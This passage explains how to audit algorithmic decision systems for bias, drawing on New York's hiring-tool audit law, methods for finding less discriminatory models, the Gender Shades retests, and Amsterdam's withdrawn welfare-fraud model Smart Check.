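Failing a legal test doesn't prove that a system is unfair, either. The 17 Native American women in the city's example are too few to support a conclusion about the tool. A well-validated test of a skill the job needs may also produce unequal selection rates because applicants have had unequal opportunities to learn it. An auditor should report legal compliance, validity and unequal results separately. For example, the auditor might find that the sales-job tool meets New York's publication rules, predicts managers' ratings but not customer retention, and selects women at 0.85 times the rate for men. A single "pass"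 would hide the second finding, which is probably the most important.

### The case for narrow, standardised audits

New York's experience suggests that responding to these weaknesses with much broader compulsory audits, covering validity, data, feedback and more protected groups, could make the audits even harder to check if the instructions are vague. The audits required by Local Law 144 are already narrow, but employers and auditors still carried them out in incompatible ways because they could choose which data to use, how to pool it and what format to report it in. Gerchick and colleagues do recommend one of these additions, testing for bias against more groups.

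A narrow audit with fixed instructions lets readers compare employers, gives auditors less freedom to pick flattering data, and allows a regulator to check the results without being an expert. If employers had been required to submit their counts through a standard form, software could have rejected every impact ratio above 1 immediately. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number, the date of first use and the period the data cover. They also want a public collection of all audits, with old reports kept available.

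The form should also cover one position at one employer, use the cut-off the employer actually applied, and show how many applicants had missing information. Results from invented applicants should not count. If an employer has too few applicants for a reliable result, it should say so and publish the pooled figures separately.

Standardisation may lead employers to tune their tools to the required measure and ignore everything else, and a form designed for hiring won't suit a sepsis model. A modest name for the document, such as "selection-rate report", would make it harder to advertise as proof that a tool is free of bias. Broader audits would still be necessary where errors can do serious harm, but they require more time, more access and auditors who can defend their judgements.

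A better form won't reach employers that never submit one, so a regulator could also pick 100 job advertisements at random each year and ask each employer either to file its report or to explain in writing why its tools aren't covered. The answers would give the city its first reliable estimate of how many employers comply.

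## Turning findings into changes

An accurate audit may lead to no changes, especially where enforcement is as weak as it is in New York City. An organisation is more likely to fix a problem if it faces outside pressure and if the auditor has explained exactly what is wrong, how certain the finding is and what might fix it.

### Writing a finding

"The tool may disadvantage women" is too vague to act on. A useful finding gives the standard, the evidence, the likely cause, the people affected, the size of the problem and the auditor's confidence. For the sales-job tool, an auditor could write:

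> The agreed standard was an impact ratio of at least 0.8. From January to June, the company interviewed 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 500 women (24%), a ratio of 0.6. The gap was 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 22. Retraining the model on customer retention instead of managers' ratings cut the gap to 6 points, so the ratings probably caused most of it. If the company had interviewed men and women at equal rates, with the same total number of interviews, it would have interviewed 40 more women.

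The number of women affected depends on the comparison, so the auditor should state which one they used. For example, if the company had kept all 200 interviews with men and interviewed women at the same rate, 80 more women would have had an interview.

The auditor should also report confidence in the gap separately from confidence in its cause, because a company that disputes the cause still has to address the gap. In this example, the gap is almost certainly real, but the only evidence for its cause is one retraining experiment.

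Findings that are too general can be hard to turn into changes. HireVue commissioned the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its tools for assessing graduates, and set the audit's scope. Birhane and colleagues report that critics found the audit too high-level to support any specific demand. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a campaign group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

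### Choosing a remedy

The remedy should follow from the cause, and the auditor should say in advance what result would show that it had worked:

| Cause | Remedy | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The target is wrong | Train on a label closer to the ideal target | People with the same score have similar needs or performance in every group |
| The data cover a group poorly | Collect more records of that group | Errors fall for new people from the group |
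| Labels are less accurate for one group | Correct the labels and retrain | Blind relabelling of a new sample finds similar error rates |
| The target and data are sound but a disparity remains | Look for a different model or cut-off | The disparity shrinks on new cases and accuracy holds up |
| Staff misuse the scores | Change the screen, instructions or training | Overrides no longer make results worse for one group |
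| Nobody can find a valid target, or a simple rule works as well | Withdraw the model | The replacement does better on the same measures |

Changing the target can have a large effect, as it did with the health-care algorithm. Changing the cut-off takes less work but leaves the ranking as it was. Suppose the company interviews 500 applicants, 280 men and 220 women, instead of 320. The impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.79, but the company has to hold 180 more interviews. If the ranking undervalues women because the ratings do, it will still undervalue them.

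### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the organisation's purpose about as well as the current one, with a smaller disparity. One way to look for such an alternative is to train the same kind of model many times. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the selection of training records, so each run produces a slightly different model.

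Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, searched for less discriminatory models using public datasets about income, employment and mortgages. They drew samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A developer could therefore often reduce the gap a lot without losing much accuracy.

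A company can't retrain forever, so it needs a rule for stopping. Let *c* be the cost of training one more model and *b* the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. The company should stop when:

expected reduction from one more model ≤ *c* / *b*

If each model costs $100 to train and the company values a one-point reduction in the gap at $50,000, the company should stop training new ones once the next is expected to reduce the gap by less than 0.002 points. After 60 independent runs, the next model has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far. If a new best model would narrow the gap by one more point, the expected reduction is about 0.016 points, so the company should continue.

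The company doesn't know how much better the next model could be, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction. The limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, no matter when the company stops. In their experiments, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. Their cautious method typically continued for tens of models longer than necessary.

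Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but commercial models can use millions of records and cost far more. Larger datasets would probably also make the models more alike, leaving less to gain from choosing among them. The company should test the model with the smallest gap on new data, since the best result out of 60 is probably partly due to luck.

It isn't clear under US law how much a company must spend on the search, and a company could justify stopping early by putting a low value on fairness. With this method, an outsider can at least estimate what value would justify stopping at that point. But the method covers only the kind of retraining the company tried. A company could train a thousand models on unfair ratings and still miss an improvement that a better label would bring.

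### Showing that an alternative exists

Someone who sues a company over a disparity may have to prove that an alternative exists, usually without the company's data or computers. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose doing this with small models. The claimant needs the test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the company's model size and the amount of data it trained on. The procedure is:

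1. Train several small models, each with a different penalty for unequal selection rates.
2. Measure each model's prediction error and selection-rate gap on the test data.
3. Draw a curve through the best results, which shows the lowest error achieved at each gap.
4. Repeat with other model sizes or amounts of data, if the budget allows.
5. Use a formula to predict where the curve would lie for a model as large as the company's.

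The formula works because, under Cen and colleagues' assumptions, a larger model or dataset lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. Small models can therefore reveal the shape, and the size of the company's model and dataset determines how far to lower the curve.

Let *L* be the prediction error, Δ the gap, *f*\* the company's model and *f* another model of the same size. The claimant wants to show that some *f* exists for which:

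*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) and Δ(*f*) < Δ(*f*\*) − δ

Here δ is the reduction in the gap that the claimant says was possible. If the company's model has an error of 0.50 and a gap of 16 points, and the predicted curve has a gap of 6 points at the same error, the company could apparently have cut the gap by about 10 points.

The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. But setting the constants would use all seven results, leaving none to check whether the formula fits. In their experiments, they trained three models with each of 100 penalties. They used artificial data and varied the model's size but not the amount of data.

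Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because better models than the claimant's probably exist. That holds for the small models, but the prediction for a large one could be too optimistic. They found that several curves could fit the same results, and suggest that a claimant might choose one that lies below all of them. Such a curve would make the company's model look worse, so a court should ask to see the alternatives. Cen and colleagues don't know how courts would treat this evidence, but suggest it could at least support a request for more access.

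Finding the best possible alternative is harder. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proves that deciding whether an alternative exists is NP-hard even with full information, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. It also gives a method for getting arbitrarily close to the best answer, which may be enough in practice.

Auditors also have to allow for sampling error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test that assumes no alternative exists and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A company that passes the test has not proved that no alternative exists, since the sample may have been too small to detect one.

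### Whether audits change systems

The best-known evidence that an audit can change products comes from facial analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers reported the results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly two months later.

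Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The gap in this table is the difference in error rates between the best and worst of four groups, defined by sex and skin type:

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
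| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Without 2017 results for Kairos and Amazon, nobody can tell whether they had improved more slowly. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably influenced them. The improvement may not extend to other tasks. In 2019, a US government test of 189 face-recognition programs found that many were far more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American.

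IBM's retest gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 17%. IBM had counted only results in which the program was at least 99% confident. An auditor should therefore repeat the original test after a fix instead of relying on the company's retest.

Many audits have no visible effect. Birhane and colleagues compared academic audits with those by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms, consultants and companies, and concluded that only some led to accountability. They judged journalism the most effective. Journalists helped bring about a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. Campaign groups also had successes, such as a court order that stopped algorithmic cuts to disability benefits in Idaho.

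The effective audits shared a named target, a specific demand and a plan for reaching people who could force a change. Birhane and colleagues found that these mattered more than whether the auditor was an insider or when the audit took place. This is plausible, but the comparison wasn't controlled. They chose two prominent news organisations to represent journalism and counted media coverage as an impact. The effects of academic work are also harder to trace because they can take years.

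In November 2024, journalists reported that a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to flag benefit fraud was discriminatory. The data protection authority intervened in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested its own model and withdrew it without a scandal or a court case. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making this choice, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced, and the investigations could delay payments. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

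Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam prepared its welfare model. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, gave it 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs but still opposed the model. In March 2022, it argued that the experiment threatened citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

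The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The first version produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

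| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged as its main measure. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people who did not need investigation, they were about 70% more likely.

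In May 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite bias. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave more weight in training to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This nearly eliminated the nationality gap on the city's chosen measure. But the gap widened in the share of flags that were wrong, and the model's existing bias against full-time parents grew.

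The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in mid-2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a cut-off that was too low, which is unsurprising given how common cases needing investigation were in the training data. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part in the gap between men and women. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the difference would not be statistically significant. At 20% and 24.4%, it would be barely significant. The pilot also had no caseworker results from the same months for comparison,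 because the model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

People involved drew different conclusions. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had returned to caseworkers it knew were biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

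Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought no technical correction could make the project acceptable. He had warned that balancing results by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, said the technical work had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that organisations should address the causes of discrimination rather than optimise the results afterwards.

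Stopping was reasonable, because the model had failed at both its main aims. But Berkers's objection is also strong. The city had promised a report on caseworkers' bias and postponed it several times, so applicants returned to a process whose flaws nobody had fixed. An auditor who recommends withdrawing a model should also recommend tests and improvements for whatever replaces it.

The public record should change too. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last updated in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still claims that the model treats groups more equally and chooses cases better than staff do, and it omits the pilot's results.

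### When to repeat an audit

Smart Check passed the city's test on old applications and failed on new ones a year later, so even moving from a trial to live use is a reason to test again. The auditor and the organisation should agree in advance which changes require new checks:

- If the target, labels, training data or inputs change, repeat the checks on the data and the outcomes.
- If the cut-off, screen or staff instructions change, repeat the outcome checks and examine how staff use the scores.
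- If the system moves to a new job, region or group of people, check the coverage and labels as well as the outcomes.
- If a policy changes who gets help or investigation, check again how decisions affect the recorded outcomes.

A company that buys a model should have the vendor promise to report updates, because an update can alter the model without anyone at the company noticing. The company should check the model again after an update, a run of similar complaints or a change in the law.

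The organisation should test the outcomes regularly, even when it knows of no change. Once a year is a sensible minimum for a system that affects people's jobs, health or income, but the right interval also depends on the number of cases. An auditor needs about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 40% and 32%. A company with 100 female and 100 male applicants a month would take nearly six months to collect that much data.

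Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. If a company tests a fair tool every month at the 5% significance level, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A single bad month should therefore lead to a closer look at the records rather than an immediate change to the model. If the gap is large enough to do serious harm, the company can have staff review the affected decisions while the auditor investigates.
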